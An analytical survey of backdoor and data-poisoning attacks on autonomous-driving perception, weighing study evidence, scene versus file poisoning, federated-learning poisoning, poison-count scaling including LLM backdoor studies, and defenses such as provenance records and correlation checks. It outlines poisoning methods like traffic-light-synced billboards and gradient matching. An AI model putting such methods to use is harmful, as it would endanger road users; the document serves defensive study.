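| Edited or rendered recordings | Chaturvedi and colleagues | One-color patch | Edited KITTI images | Boxes that shrank |
| Edited or rendered recordings | Wang and colleagues | Graffiti and question language | Probably about 20 questions per setting | Answers the attacker wanted |
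| Edited or rendered recordings | Shuai and colleagues | Rider in yellow | Edited video clips | Rider erased, path unsafe |
| Recordings of real triggers | Gu and colleagues | Sticky note | 1 photograph | Label given to the sign |
| Recordings of real triggers | Xu and colleagues | Laser spot | 676 photographs | Signs read as "stop and yield" |
| Recordings of real triggers | Wu and colleagues | Fluorescent ink | Probably about 10 trials per position | Signs misread |
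| Recordings of real triggers | Zhao and colleagues | Person under an umbrella | 9 videos | People mislabeled or missed |
| Recordings of real triggers | Ma and colleagues | T-shirt | 19 videos | Frames in which the wearer had no box |
| Recordings of real triggers | Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Basketball | 5 angles and 5 distances | Successful frames, not defined |
| Recordings of real triggers | Dunnett and colleagues | Blue square | Photographs of real signs | Signs missed |
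| Recordings of real triggers | Ni and colleagues | Red balloon | 100 photographs | Replies advising acceleration |
| Recordings of real triggers | *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* | Cone or mud | 150 photographs | Probably the share of lane points shifted |
| Recordings of real triggers | Zhang, Zhu and colleagues | Ball, bag or box on a roof | 130 to 427 scans per object | Scans in which the car was missed |
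| Recordings of real triggers | Chaturvedi and colleagues | Painted plate | About 500 scans with images | Boxes that shrank |
| Closed-loop simulation | Chen and colleagues | Two passing cars | 100 drives per setting | Destination not reached |
| Small vehicles | Burbano and colleagues | Rhythm of the car ahead | Repeated trials with two robots | Collisions |
| Small vehicles | Zhang and colleagues | Mud | 180 runs | Lane departures |
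| Full-size car | Han and colleagues | Two traffic cones | No run count | Pictures and videos, one crash by the small vehicle |

A poisoned model or controller drove a vehicle only in the last four studies. Among these, the 180 Jetbot runs are the only test of a perception backdoor with a reported number of trials.

A high frame count can also make a sample look larger than it is. Patel and colleagues recorded 60 images a second, so if they kept every frame near a light, their 37,200 poisoned images came from about ten minutes of driving. They partly made up for this by repeating the experiment with billboards at different, randomly chosen lights.

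### How much 19 successes in 20 runs establish

In the attack's best Jetbot result, with mud stickers and a level camera, the car left its lane in 19 of 20 runs (95%). A less reliable attack could have produced this result by luck. If the true success rate were 80%, about 7% of such experiments would end with 19 or 20 successes.

A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The textbook formula, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, works badly for small samples and extreme rates. Here it gives 85% to 105%, and no success rate can exceed 100%. The Wilson interval avoids this problem:

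$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With $\hat p=0.95$, $n=20$ and $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence, the numerator is $1.046\pm0.135$ and the denominator is 1.192. The interval runs from 76% to 99%.

The Jetbot's weakest result with a trigger was 15 lane departures in 20 runs, with a dirty lens in bright light. The interval for that result, 53% to 89%, overlaps the first interval, so the trials don't establish that the attack works less well in those conditions. They do establish that mud makes lane departures more likely. On a clean road with a clean lens, the car left its lane only once in 20 runs in each of two conditions, and the interval for that result has an upper limit of 24%.

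Narrowing the range around 95% to two percentage points on either side would take about 460 runs. Every run used the same robot, trained network, stretch of road and five stickers, so more runs would reduce only the uncertainty due to chance. They wouldn't show what happens if any of those conditions changes.

### Where simulation departs from the road

Simulators build streets from a limited set of 3D models and textures, and a detector trained on those images can be fragile in ways that a commercial one might not be. When Li and colleagues added simulated snow to scenes with a pedestrian crossing suddenly, YOLOv5's average precision fell from 0.883 to 0.072. In the same kind of scene, the backdoor lowered it only from 0.910 to 0.676. A detector this sensitive to snow is a poor substitute for one trained on real winter roads, and its response to a trigger may be equally unrepresentative.

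Simulations also simplify traffic, a weakness Li and colleagues criticize in earlier closed-loop benchmarks. They note a similar weakness in recorded data, since 75% of the validation scenes in nuScenes show a car driving straight ahead without interacting with anyone. *DriveE2E* (2025) takes traffic movements recorded by roadside sensors and replays them in CARLA at digital copies of the same intersections. The traffic is more realistic, but the car's camera images still come from the simulator.

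Many simulated tests also cover only a short stretch of road. *AD²* (2026) studies run-time attacks on two end-to-end driving systems along one 1,130-meter route with dense traffic. Both systems face the same junctions, which makes comparisons precise, but testing on a single route can't show whether the attacks would work elsewhere.

The size and direction of the difference between digital and physical results depend on the trigger, the sensor and the distances in the test, so no standard correction converts one into the other. Dunnett and colleagues' blue square worked less well on real signs than in edited images, while the ball on a car roof worked better in front of a real LiDAR unit than in edited scans.

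### Why a misread frame may not change the driving

Driving software rarely acts on a single frame. A tracker links detections over time, starting a track after an object has appeared in several consecutive frames and deleting it only after a run of misses. Baidu's Apollo software deletes a track after six missed frames. If a detector misses an object in 10% of frames, and the misses are independent, the probability of six in a row is one in a million. If it misses 98% of frames, the probability is 89%. Two attacks that both cause errors can therefore affect a car very differently.

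Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured this effect for printed patches that hide stop signs from cleanly trained detectors. They filmed real signs with the patches from 45 to 4 meters away and calculated how often each detector found the sign at each distance. They then ran a complete driving system in a simulator, dropping sign detections at random at the measured rates. In ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph, the simulated car never ran a stop sign, although the most successful patch had an average success rate of 71.2% per frame.

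Most of that 71.2% was not the patch's doing, as the detection rates for the patch and its target, YOLOv2, make clear.

| Distance | Plain sign detected | Sign with patch detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

The detector couldn't find even a plain sign beyond 20 meters, but the average includes every miss at that distance as a success for the patch. A plain sign would score 66.4% by the same calculation. Between 10 and 20 meters, the detector found the sign slightly more often with the patch than without it.

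The distance at which detection fails also matters, because the simulated car needed about 15 meters to stop from 30 mph. An attacker has to make the tracker lose the sign before the car gets that close. Errors farther away don't matter if the detector finds the sign in time. With another patch, aimed at YOLOv3, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 meters, which was enough for the tracker to keep it.

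This protection depends on the car's settings and on the attacker's design. When the simulated car braked more gently, at 3.4 instead of 6 m/s², one of the original patches caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings. Wang and colleagues then redesigned the patches for the distances at which the car had to decide whether to stop, and the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. An older adversarial T-shirt made the simulated car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs with its original design and in 82% after a redesign.

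The simulation may understate the effect of all the attacks because it dropped each frame independently. On a road, whatever hides a sign in one frame usually hides it in the next, and long runs of misses make a tracker delete an object.

Maps and separate checks by other sensors can also correct an error. A map that includes a stop sign can make up for a failure to detect it, but a map can't show where a pedestrian is. The vehicle may also slow down for another reason, such as a car ahead.

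Small errors can still pass through all of these stages. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) tested a run-time attack in CARLA on two cars that share what their LiDAR sensors detect. One car falsified its data so that a stopped vehicle appeared up to half a meter from its true position, just outside the other car's lane. The other car's tracking, prediction and cruise control were working, but it braked late in four of ten cases. In the worst case, it was still traveling at 22 km/h a tenth of a second before impact. The rate is uncertain, with an interval from 17% to 69%, but the late braking shows that software after the detector doesn't reliably remove plausible-looking errors.

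### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical adversarial attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. Later tests on commercial cars also used one car model each, so they couldn't show whether the result was typical. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all made by the 15 best-selling brands in the United States.

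The researchers reproduced three published methods for hiding signs with printed patches. Because the cars' software is secret, they computed the patches on two public detectors and relied on them also working on the cars. They put up stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on an empty rooftop parking lot and drove past at 5 mph. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign and patch. They tested each combination three times.

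Without patches, the cars displayed the signs every time. With patches, the attack failed in all three runs for 28 of the 30 combinations and succeeded in all three for the other two, an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successes involved the same car's stop-sign function, and that car still recognized every speed-limit sign correctly. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% when patches made for one detector were used on another.

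With only three runs per combination, three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 44%, and no successes with a rate as high as 56%. The overall pattern is much more reliable than the result for any single combination. Wang and colleagues explain that three runs with each of 14 signs took more than two hours per car, and that the daylight would have changed during the test if they had done 30 runs with each sign.

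These tests are more realistic than laboratory ones partly because they took place in daylight. Light levels on the rooftop were 25,000 to 30,000 lux, compared with about 1,000 lux for the "bright light" in the Jetbot trials.

### Remembered signs

Wang and colleagues found a partial explanation for the failures. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. They had stored its type and position until they passed it, whereas ordinary tracking typically drops a hidden object within three seconds.

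To hide a sign from such a car, a patch has to work throughout the approach, while a phantom sign needs to fool the car only once. Suppose the approach contains $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to memorize a sign, and the attack works with probability $f_j$ in stretch $j$. Then

$$P(\text{hidden})=\prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j,\qquad P(\text{phantom})=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j).$$

Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success in each of five stretches of the approach to a sign. A hiding attack must succeed in all five, so it works 3% of the time, while a phantom attack needs only one and works 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues applied these formulas to patches they had printed and filmed outdoors, with full knowledge of the detector. The success rate for hiding signs fell from 56.8% per frame to 6.6% over the whole approach for one patch, from 47.5% to 5.2% for another, and from 87.1%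 to 45.1% for the strongest. Per frame, the strongest method was about three times as successful at hiding signs as at creating phantom ones, but over the whole approach its phantom attack succeeded more often, at 87.6%.

Memory can't explain every failure, because the car that didn't store signs also resisted all six patches used against it. Those patches probably didn't affect its detector strongly enough. The formulas also treat the stretches as independent, but a patch that works well in one stretch will often work well in the next, so the true rates for hiding are probably higher than the products.

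The low speed of the rooftop drives may also have made hiding attacks look weaker than they would be in traffic. If a sign is detectable from 30 meters and a car needs one second to store it in memory, the approach lasts about 13 seconds at 5 mph but only about two at 30 mph. A patch with a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each second would hide it for the whole approach 24% of the time at 5 mph and 79% of the time at 30 mph.

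### What carries over to backdoors

The 6.67% success rate is not an estimate of how often backdoors would succeed, because the patches had to work on detectors their designers had never seen, while a backdoor is part of the victim's own network. The results for patches designed with full knowledge of the detector are a closer comparison, although those detectors were trained on clean data.

The effects of tracking, memory and braking distance also apply to backdoors, because the software that tracks objects and decides when to brake receives only the detector's output, whatever caused the error. A backdoor that makes an object disappear has to work in nearly every frame at the distances where the car decides whether to brake. The T-shirt that hid its wearer in about 98% of frames might do this, at least over the short distances in the videos. A backdoor that creates false objects, like the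 one in Safety2Drive, has to work in far fewer frames if the car remembers what it has detected.

When a trigger makes a car misread one sign as another, the result depends on whether the car's later readings of the sign replace earlier ones, a question Wang and colleagues left open. If the car keeps its first reading, an attacker has to fool it from far away. Fluorescent ink that works in daylight only within about two meters would then have no effect, because the car would already have stored the correct sign. If the car uses its latest reading, the same ink might change the stored speed limit just before the car passes the sign.

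This kind of memory would offer little protection against Patel and colleagues' billboards, because a traffic light can change at any moment and the car can't rely on the color it saw earlier. An end-to-end model may combine information over time within the network itself. It learns to do this from the same training data, so an attacker who can poison those data may be able to corrupt the memory along with the detection.

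Even the commercial tests did not measure how the car drove. Wang and colleagues tested a complete sign-recognition system, but they recorded what the car displayed to its driver, not whether it braked.

### The record of real incidents

There is no known documented case of anyone poisoning a production driving system. NIST's taxonomy lists none, but it is not a register of crashes. Gupta and Passerone open their survey with a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida and a self-driving Uber's collision with a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. They cite both accidents as evidence that perception systems lack robustness, not as attacks.

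The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none has happened. A crash caused by a backdoor would look like an ordinary perception error unless investigators recognized the trigger or examined the training data. Outside researchers can buy cars and test them against printed patches, but they can't reliably find out whether a car has a backdoor this way because they would have to guess the trigger.

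No study in the table both poisons a model through scenes that a vehicle recorded on real roads and triggers the backdoor on real roads. Patel and colleagues come closest in method because both the poison and the trigger are part of the street, but the street is simulated. Ma and colleagues trained and tested on unedited images of a real T-shirt, but they did not test whether an outsider's change to a scene would survive a company's own recording and labeling.

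## Physical and digital poisoning compared

Physical and digital poisoning can teach a network the same false rule. In physical poisoning, the attacker alters a scene that cars will record, for example by renting a screen beside a traffic light. This requires no breach of the developer's systems, and the labels stay correct, so auditing them won't reveal the attack. But the attacker has to leave the altered scene in public view while the cars are recording, and can't be sure that any recording will reach the training set. In digital poisoning, the attacker edits the training files and directly controls the images, labels or both, but must first gain access to the data or become one of its suppliers.

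| | Scene poisoning | File poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Access | A place that the victim's cars pass | The files, or a role as supplier or labeler |
| Labels | Correct, set by the developer | Set by the attacker, or left correct |
| Number of examples | Depends on traffic and data selection | Chosen by the attacker |
| Cost and exposure | Rent, equipment and weeks in public view | Little per image, but a risk in gaining access |
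| Data selection | May discard every altered recording | No obstacle if the attacker edits the final set |
| Match with the real trigger | Same object, seen by the victim's own cameras | Depends on the quality of the editing |
| Traces | The object itself, witnesses, rental records | Access logs, supplier records, wrong labels |

The training cue matches the real trigger better in scene poisoning than in digital poisoning, but only for conditions the cars happened to record. When Patel and colleagues moved their simulated billboards a few meters before the test, the attack worked about as well as before. Digitally drawn triggers can cover more conditions, as the laser experiment suggested.

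### From the roadside to the training set

Large fleets record a lot of driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, an online safety dashboard, reports nearly 2 billion miles driven in 2025 with FSD (Supervised), the company's driver-assistance system. Waymo drives millions of miles a week and uses exabytes of data in its training cycle (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). With this much data, getting a car to record a billboard is probably easier than getting the developer to select that recording for training.

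Waymo starts from driving that went badly, generates better alternatives, and trains on those. A billboard that matches the traffic light gives the car no reason to drive badly, so this process would tend to skip it unless something else went wrong at the same intersection. Tesla's process may help an attacker more. According to KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site that reported on a Tesla talk, the company picks the most diverse and valuable clips from its fleet's recordings. A screen that changes with the traffic light is unusual, so Tesla might select clips of it, but might also keep only a few of many similar ones. The same report says that avoiding spurious correlations in these data is extremely challenging.

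Suppose that 50 fleet cars a day pass each of three billboards for 30 days, for a total of 4,500 passes. If the developer keeps one pass in 1,000 and uses 20 images from each, about 90 poisoned images enter the training set. If it keeps one in 10,000, there is a 64% chance that no poisoned images enter the set. The attacker would not know whether any had.

Developers also rely less on human labelers than they once did. In an older talk summarized by Scale AI, a labeling contractor, Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov described a shift from human toward automatic labeling. This leaves fewer outsiders able to change labels, but a poisoned automatic labeler could repeat its error across every recording it processed. Scene poisoning works as well with automatic labels as with human ones, as long as the labeler labels the lamp correctly.

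### Contractors, public datasets and shared drives

In several published scenarios, the attackers are labeling contractors. But contractors who return only labels can use only triggers that already appear in the images, such as a person under an umbrella.

An attacker who spreads poisoned data through a public dataset, as in the study of painted plates and LiDAR, needs no contact with the victim. Releasing an altered copy costs little and can reach many developers, but a company that trains mainly on its own fleet's recordings may never use that copy.

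People who contribute their own drives can control both what happens in front of the camera and the files they upload. The label for path-prediction models is often the path the car took, so a contributor could poison the data without editing anything, by turning whenever a chosen cue appeared. This falls between scene and file poisoning, since the label accurately records bad driving. Waymo is less exposed to this attack because its autonomous mileage now far exceeds its manual driving data.

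### Federated learning

In federated learning, each car trains a copy of the model on its own recordings and sends only the updated weights to a server, which combines them. This saves bandwidth and protects privacy, but the developer can't check the images for strange objects or wrong labels. Garg, Jönsson and colleagues simulated such a fleet with 40 cars, four of them malicious, in *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024).

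The network predicts the car's path as 17 points from a single camera image. Training ran for 30 rounds. In each round, every car had 60 new images, and the server used the updates from ten randomly chosen cars. The malicious cars pasted a red square into 30% of their images and bent the last five points of the path to the right. On average, one of the ten chosen cars was malicious, so about 18 of the 600 images used in each round contained the square, or about 540 images (3%) over the whole training. About 30% of rounds would have included no malicious car.

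The researchers compared the average error of the predicted path on test images with and without the square. With no defense, the error was 3.19 without the square and 3.52 with it, a rise of about 10%. The attack moved only five of the 17 points, so averaging over all of them makes its effect look smaller. With six defenses, which mostly reject or give less weight to suspicious updates, the difference ranged from 0.06 to 0.39. Even with the defense that reduced it to 0.06, the predicted paths still turned when the square was present.

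Garg and colleagues poisoned image files using a digital trigger, a square pattern. Their only physical test used a photograph of a person beside a road in Singapore, showing the pattern on a computer screen. The poisoned model steered right, away from the intended direction. For comparison, they edited the whole person out of the photograph, so the test doesn't show whether the pattern or the pedestrian caused the turn. They also divided the images among the cars at random. A real car's recordings would share the same streets and weather, so honest updates would differ more from car to car and malicious ones would be harder to detect.

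### Thirty-six images or three billboards

The number of poisoned images an attacker needs depends heavily on the network. Zhang and colleagues report results for the mud attack BadLANE on four lane detectors, with about 36 images poisoned, 1% of TuSimple's training set. The attack scored 74% on LaneATT, which is about half the possible effect after correction for what a failed attack scores. With the same correction, it achieved about 37% of the possible effect on PolyLaneNet, 74% on a newer version of UltraFast and 81% on RESA.

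If the images are spread evenly across Patel and colleagues' 37 traffic lights, poisoning three lights takes about 3,000 images, or 8% of the data. That is more than 80 times as many images as BadLANE used, but the two attacks differ in almost every other respect, so the ratio doesn't measure the relative efficiency of scene poisoning.

BadLANE uses wrong labels. A lane label shifted by 60 pixels contradicts the paint on the road, and only the mud in the image could explain it, so the network has to associate the mud with the shift to reduce its loss on those images. The billboard images have correct labels, which the network can predict from the lamp as well as from the billboard. The outcome measures also differ. BadLANE's figure counts lane points close to a chosen position, while the billboard figure is a drop in overall accuracy.

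The 3,000 images also contain less variety than one would expect from so many, since they could come from under a minute of video at three places. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, picked their images at random from a whole dataset.

### Does the number or the share matter?

In a fleet's training set of 100 million images, 3,000 poisoned ones would make up 0.003%. If an attack's success depends on the poisoned share of the data, the attacker would need about 8,000 billboards to get back to 8%. If it depends on the absolute number of poisoned images, three billboards might still be enough.

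The best evidence that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the training data comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, but with 100 they did not. Those 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In fine-tuning, too, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

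*SilentCall* (2026) found a similar pattern in language models that operate software tools. In 161 training runs, no backdoor reached a 90% success rate with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up nearly half of the data. But the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so this is a much weaker test of dilution than the one by Souly and colleagues.

A simple model suggests when each measure should matter. Let $w$ be the strength of the false rule, $m$ the number of poisoned examples and $N$ the size of the dataset. Each poisoned example adds $g$ to $w$ when the network trains on it. If the network forgets nothing, one pass through the data gives

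$$w = g\,m,$$

and $N$ has no effect. Now suppose that the network trains on $b$ examples at each step and loses a fraction $r$ of the rule per step. An average step contains $mb/N$ poisoned examples, so $w$ stops growing when $g\,mb/N = r\,w$, which gives

$$w=\frac{g\,b}{r}\cdot\frac{m}{N}.$$

The share now determines the result. Real training lies between these cases. Souly and colleagues' main results resemble the case without forgetting, but further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor in their experiments.

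Studies of models that process images have not established whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned examples in the training data or on their number. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), image triggers that performed poorly at a poisoning rate of 1% worked reliably at about 5%. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that three attacks failed completely at 0.1%. Zhao and colleagues found that their umbrella attack stopped improving above 0.9%, or about 1,060 photographs. Raising the share in a dataset of fixed size also raises the number, so these results cannot separate the two effects.

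Poisoning rates are also hard to compare between attacks. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defenses, points out that a clean-label attacker can't poison more images than the target class contains. In a dataset with 100 classes of equal size, poisoning an entire class affects only 1% of the data.

Souly and colleagues' result may not apply to billboards, mainly because the billboard images are correctly labeled. In their experiments, clean text never trained the models to predict gibberish, so the poisoned documents kept producing a large loss until the model learned the trigger. With a billboard, clean images of other traffic lights teach the network to recognize the color from the lamps. If they raise the probability it gives to the correct color from 0.6 to 0.99, the training signal linking the billboard to that color becomes forty times weaker. More clean data can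 therefore weaken a scene attack even if the network forgets nothing. This doesn't protect against BadLANE, because its labels are false and a detector's error on them stays just as large as it gets better at finding the true lanes.

A billboard's appearance also changes with distance, angle and light, unlike the fixed text of a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues studied only a few simple behaviors and leave open whether more complex ones need more data. Developers also process their models further. Waymo, for example, uses large "teacher" models to train the smaller ones that run in its cars, and a backdoor might not carry over if the trigger never appears in the data for that step. A direct test would keep three billboards in the simulated town and increase the clean images tenfold, then a hundredfold. No published driving study is known to have done this.

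### Real objects in face recognition

The most detailed comparison of real and edited triggers comes from face recognition. For *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, with and without seven ordinary objects used as triggers. They labelled the photographs showing a trigger with the wrong person's name and mixed them into the training data. This attack poisons the dataset files, but the photographs themselves are unedited.

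The first three columns of results show the success rate when a quarter of the training data was poisoned. The last column covers a hypothetical case in which a dishonest crowdworker supplies the photographs for only ten of 75 people and poisons a quarter of those photographs.

| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | VGG16, ten of 75 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored dots | 100% | 96% | 98% | 85% |
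| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 97% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 99% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 68% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | – |

Networks without a backdoor scored 10%, presumably because one person in ten was the target. The attacks needed 15% to 25% of the data to be poisoned, a far higher share than BadLANE, but the dataset was very small.

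Earrings failed because of their position. When the researchers used image editing to move the earrings onto the face, the success rate on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving sunglasses off the face lowered their success rate from 99% to 81%. The networks had learned to rely on the middle of the face and made little use of its edges. A roadside object could fail for the same reason if a driving network has already learned to rely mainly on the road or the lamp.

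Wenger and colleagues then trained networks on photographs with sunglasses or a bandana pasted in and tested them on people wearing the real objects. The real objects worked about as well as the pasted ones, so for these triggers an attacker gains little from taking real photographs. The sunglasses and bandana are large and were close to the camera. The small blue square on traffic signs worked less well on real signs than in edited images, so this result may not apply to every trigger on the road.

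Defenses designed for digital patterns mostly missed physical triggers. Spectral Signatures, which looks for training images that produce unusual activity inside the network, found only about 40% of the poisoned photographs. Removing those and retraining lowered the attack's success rate by less than two percentage points. The researchers think that ordinary objects produce activity too similar to that of clean images.

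### Triggers already in the data

An attacker who can change labels may not need new photographs. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two large public collections, ImageNet and Open Images, for objects that often appear together. They built a graph linking kinds of object that appear in the same photograph, then looked for those with many strong links, such as jeans, chairs and wheels. An attacker could use any of these as a trigger for the objects linked to it by relabeling the photographs that contain both.

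With triggers from Open Images and 20% of the data poisoned, the networks gave the attacker's label to 68% of images with the trigger, while a clean network never did. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 79% to 72%, a drop that a careful developer would probably notice. The researchers left out triggers such as hands and eyes because people appear in so many pictures that the backdoor would activate by accident. Wheels would cause the same problem in road scenes. They appear in thousands of recordings, which gives an attacker plenty of material, but a backdoor triggered by them would be discovered on the first test drive.

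Networks can also acquire backdoors without an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) examined 56 ordinary models from the internet and found 315 natural backdoors, cues that change the output much as a planted trigger would. Finding a trigger in a driving model would therefore not prove that someone planted it. An investigator would have to trace the training images that contain the cue. With scene poisoning, these images might all come from a few intersections, which would point to whoever rented the screens there. With file poisoning, they might come from one supplier or from a public download with no reliable history.

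### Real objects with correct labels

Wenger and colleagues' attacks all used wrong labels. In *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World*, Dao, Le and colleagues (2024) describe a baseline called the naive attack, which is the closest test of scene poisoning outside driving. They added correctly labeled photographs of the target person wearing sunglasses to the training data, then checked whether the network would mistake another person in sunglasses for the target.

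The attack mostly failed. For four of the five pairs of people the researchers tested, the success rate was 0%, whether the added photographs made up 5% or 10% of the target's images. For the fifth pair, the rate was 35% with 5% added photographs and 81.5% with 10%, but that network already made the mistake 26% of the time without any poisoned photographs. The researchers suspect that the target's ordinary eyeglasses looked like the sunglasses.

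This is a serious objection to scene poisoning. In the four failed cases, the sunglasses predicted the target's name perfectly wherever they appeared in training, just as the billboards predicted the color of the light, but the networks still didn't learn to rely on them. This is probably because they had less left to learn. Dao and colleagues started from a network trained on a large collection of faces, and its accuracy on clean images was above 99%. Patel and colleagues' classifier was initially wrong about a third of the time in the new town. The billboards also appeared in at least 8% of the images of each light color, while 10% of one person's photographs is only about 1% of a dataset with ten people. A mature fleet model that already classifies traffic lights well is closer to the face network in both respects.

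Dao and colleagues had much more success when they edited the target's photographs. Their strongest method, gradient matching, makes small changes to the pixels so that correctly labeled photographs affect training in the same way as mislabeled ones would. It minimizes

$$1-\frac{\nabla L_{\text{poison}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{adv}}}{\lVert\nabla L_{\text{poison}}\rVert\,\lVert\nabla L_{\text{adv}}\rVert},$$

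where $\nabla L_{\text{poison}}$ is the change to the network's weights that the edited photographs call for, and $\nabla L_{\text{adv}}$ is the change that would make the network mistake the second person in sunglasses for the target. The expression is zero when both point in the same direction. The edited photographs contain no sunglasses, so a person checking the data sees neither a trigger nor a wrong label.

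The success rate was between 97.8% and 100% for all five pairs when 10% of the target's photographs were edited and each pixel was changed by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. With a limit of eight levels, it ranged from 0% to 98%. In a test with animals, a tennis ball made the network misclassify a cat as another species at most 36% of the time, perhaps because a ball hides much less of a cat than sunglasses hide of a face. The method requires access to the training files and knowledge of the network's design, so someone who controls only a street scene can't use it.

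On this evidence, file poisoning is much more reliable than scene poisoning, even when the labels have to be correct. Scene poisoning remains a concern mainly because securing the files and checking the labels doesn't stop it.

Dao and colleagues also measured accidental activations. The attack was meant to work for only one person, but the network mistook other people wearing the trigger for the target in 13.9% of cases with sunglasses and 12.5% with a fake beard. Adding a term to the attack's loss that penalizes these mistakes lowered the rates to 2.5% and 3.9%. Objects that merely resembled the trigger activated the fake-beard backdoor about half the time, with or without the extra term, and the sunglasses backdoor less than 1% of the time.

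A scene attacker can't add a term to a loss function. They could show similar pictures beside other lights without matching them to the lights' colors, but that would take more screens and time, and the developer might not select those recordings. If the trigger looked like an ordinary advertisement, the same company's posters elsewhere in the city could set off the backdoor during the developer's tests.

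## Detecting and preventing planted correlations

A developer can look for a planted correlation in the training data, in the finished network or in the network's behavior on the road. These match the three attack surfaces that Gupta and Passerone distinguish in vehicle vision systems (data, model and input). Finding and removing the correlation in the data is the most direct defense, because the network then can't learn it. However, most measured results are for finished networks and run-time checks.

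### Records and label audits

A provenance record includes which car recorded a training example, when and where it did so, and who labeled the example. If the car also computes a hash of each recording, a short code that changes whenever the file does, the developer can detect later edits. This would expose a contractor who pasted cones into the developer's own images, but not a data vendor who edits images before computing the hash. Neither the record nor the hash prevents scene poisoning, because the car has made an authentic recording of an altered street. If someone later suspects an intersection, though, the developer can use the record to find every image from it.

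In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a US intelligence research program on backdoors. They consider it impractical for any single organization to vet all the public datasets and pretrained models it uses. They recommend combining careful data sourcing with model checks, run-time filters and continuous monitoring.

In a label audit, someone compares a sample of images with their labels. Suppose an attacker has shifted the lanes in 36 of TuSimple's 3,626 training images, about the smallest number in the BadLANE tests. A checker who examines 100 random images has a 63% chance of seeing at least one of them, and examining 300 raises the chance to about 95%. With Patel and colleagues' billboards, a checker would find no wrong labels in any number of images, because a lamp labeled red really is red. The attack relies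 on one billboard picture always appearing with one lamp color, which nobody can notice from a single image.

Checkers also need to see the images the network receives, because in the second cone attack by Han and colleagues, the label contradicts the image only after the training software has shrunk it. The researchers tried to remove the hidden picture with a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, but the restored image still contained the cones. They suggest, but did not test, cropping or rotating images before shrinking them.

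Forensic software can find some edited images, but it missed almost all of the DBALD images in *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*. Images from scene poisoning contain no edits for such software to find.

### Cues that predict the label too well

To find scene poisoning, a developer has to search the images for anything besides the traffic light itself that predicts the light's color. Software could list the objects and pictures in every image, then calculate how often each one appears with red, yellow and green. In Patel and colleagues' simulated town, the billboard pictures would stand out because each one always appears with the same color.

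Perfect prediction is suspicious only if the images come from many separate occasions. If every green image from an intersection was recorded during a single green phase, a bus waiting there also predicts green perfectly. If a picture unconnected with the light appeared in 20 separate phases, the probability that the light was green in all of them would be $(1/3)^{20}$, or about three in ten billion. Even a search through 10,000 cues would be very unlikely to produce such a match by chance.

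Ordinary traffic is also correlated with the color of traffic lights. Cars ahead show their brake lights at red and move off at green, so a cue can be highly predictive without anyone having planted it. But brake lights predict the color at almost every intersection, while a planted picture predicts it only where the attacker controls a screen. Comparing intersections can therefore help distinguish planted cues from ordinary ones.

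### A comparison between intersections

Suppose a developer covers the traffic lights in all the images and trains a second network, used only for this check, to guess the color from the rest of the scene. The developer tests it on recordings from other days at 37 intersections, three of which have an attacker's screens. The figures in the table are invented.

| Intersections | Test images | Correct guesses with the lamp covered | Share |
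|---|---|---|---|
| 34 without screens | 34,000 | 18,700 | 55% |
| 3 with screens | 3,000 | 2,970 | 99% |
| All 37 | 37,000 | 21,670 | 59% |

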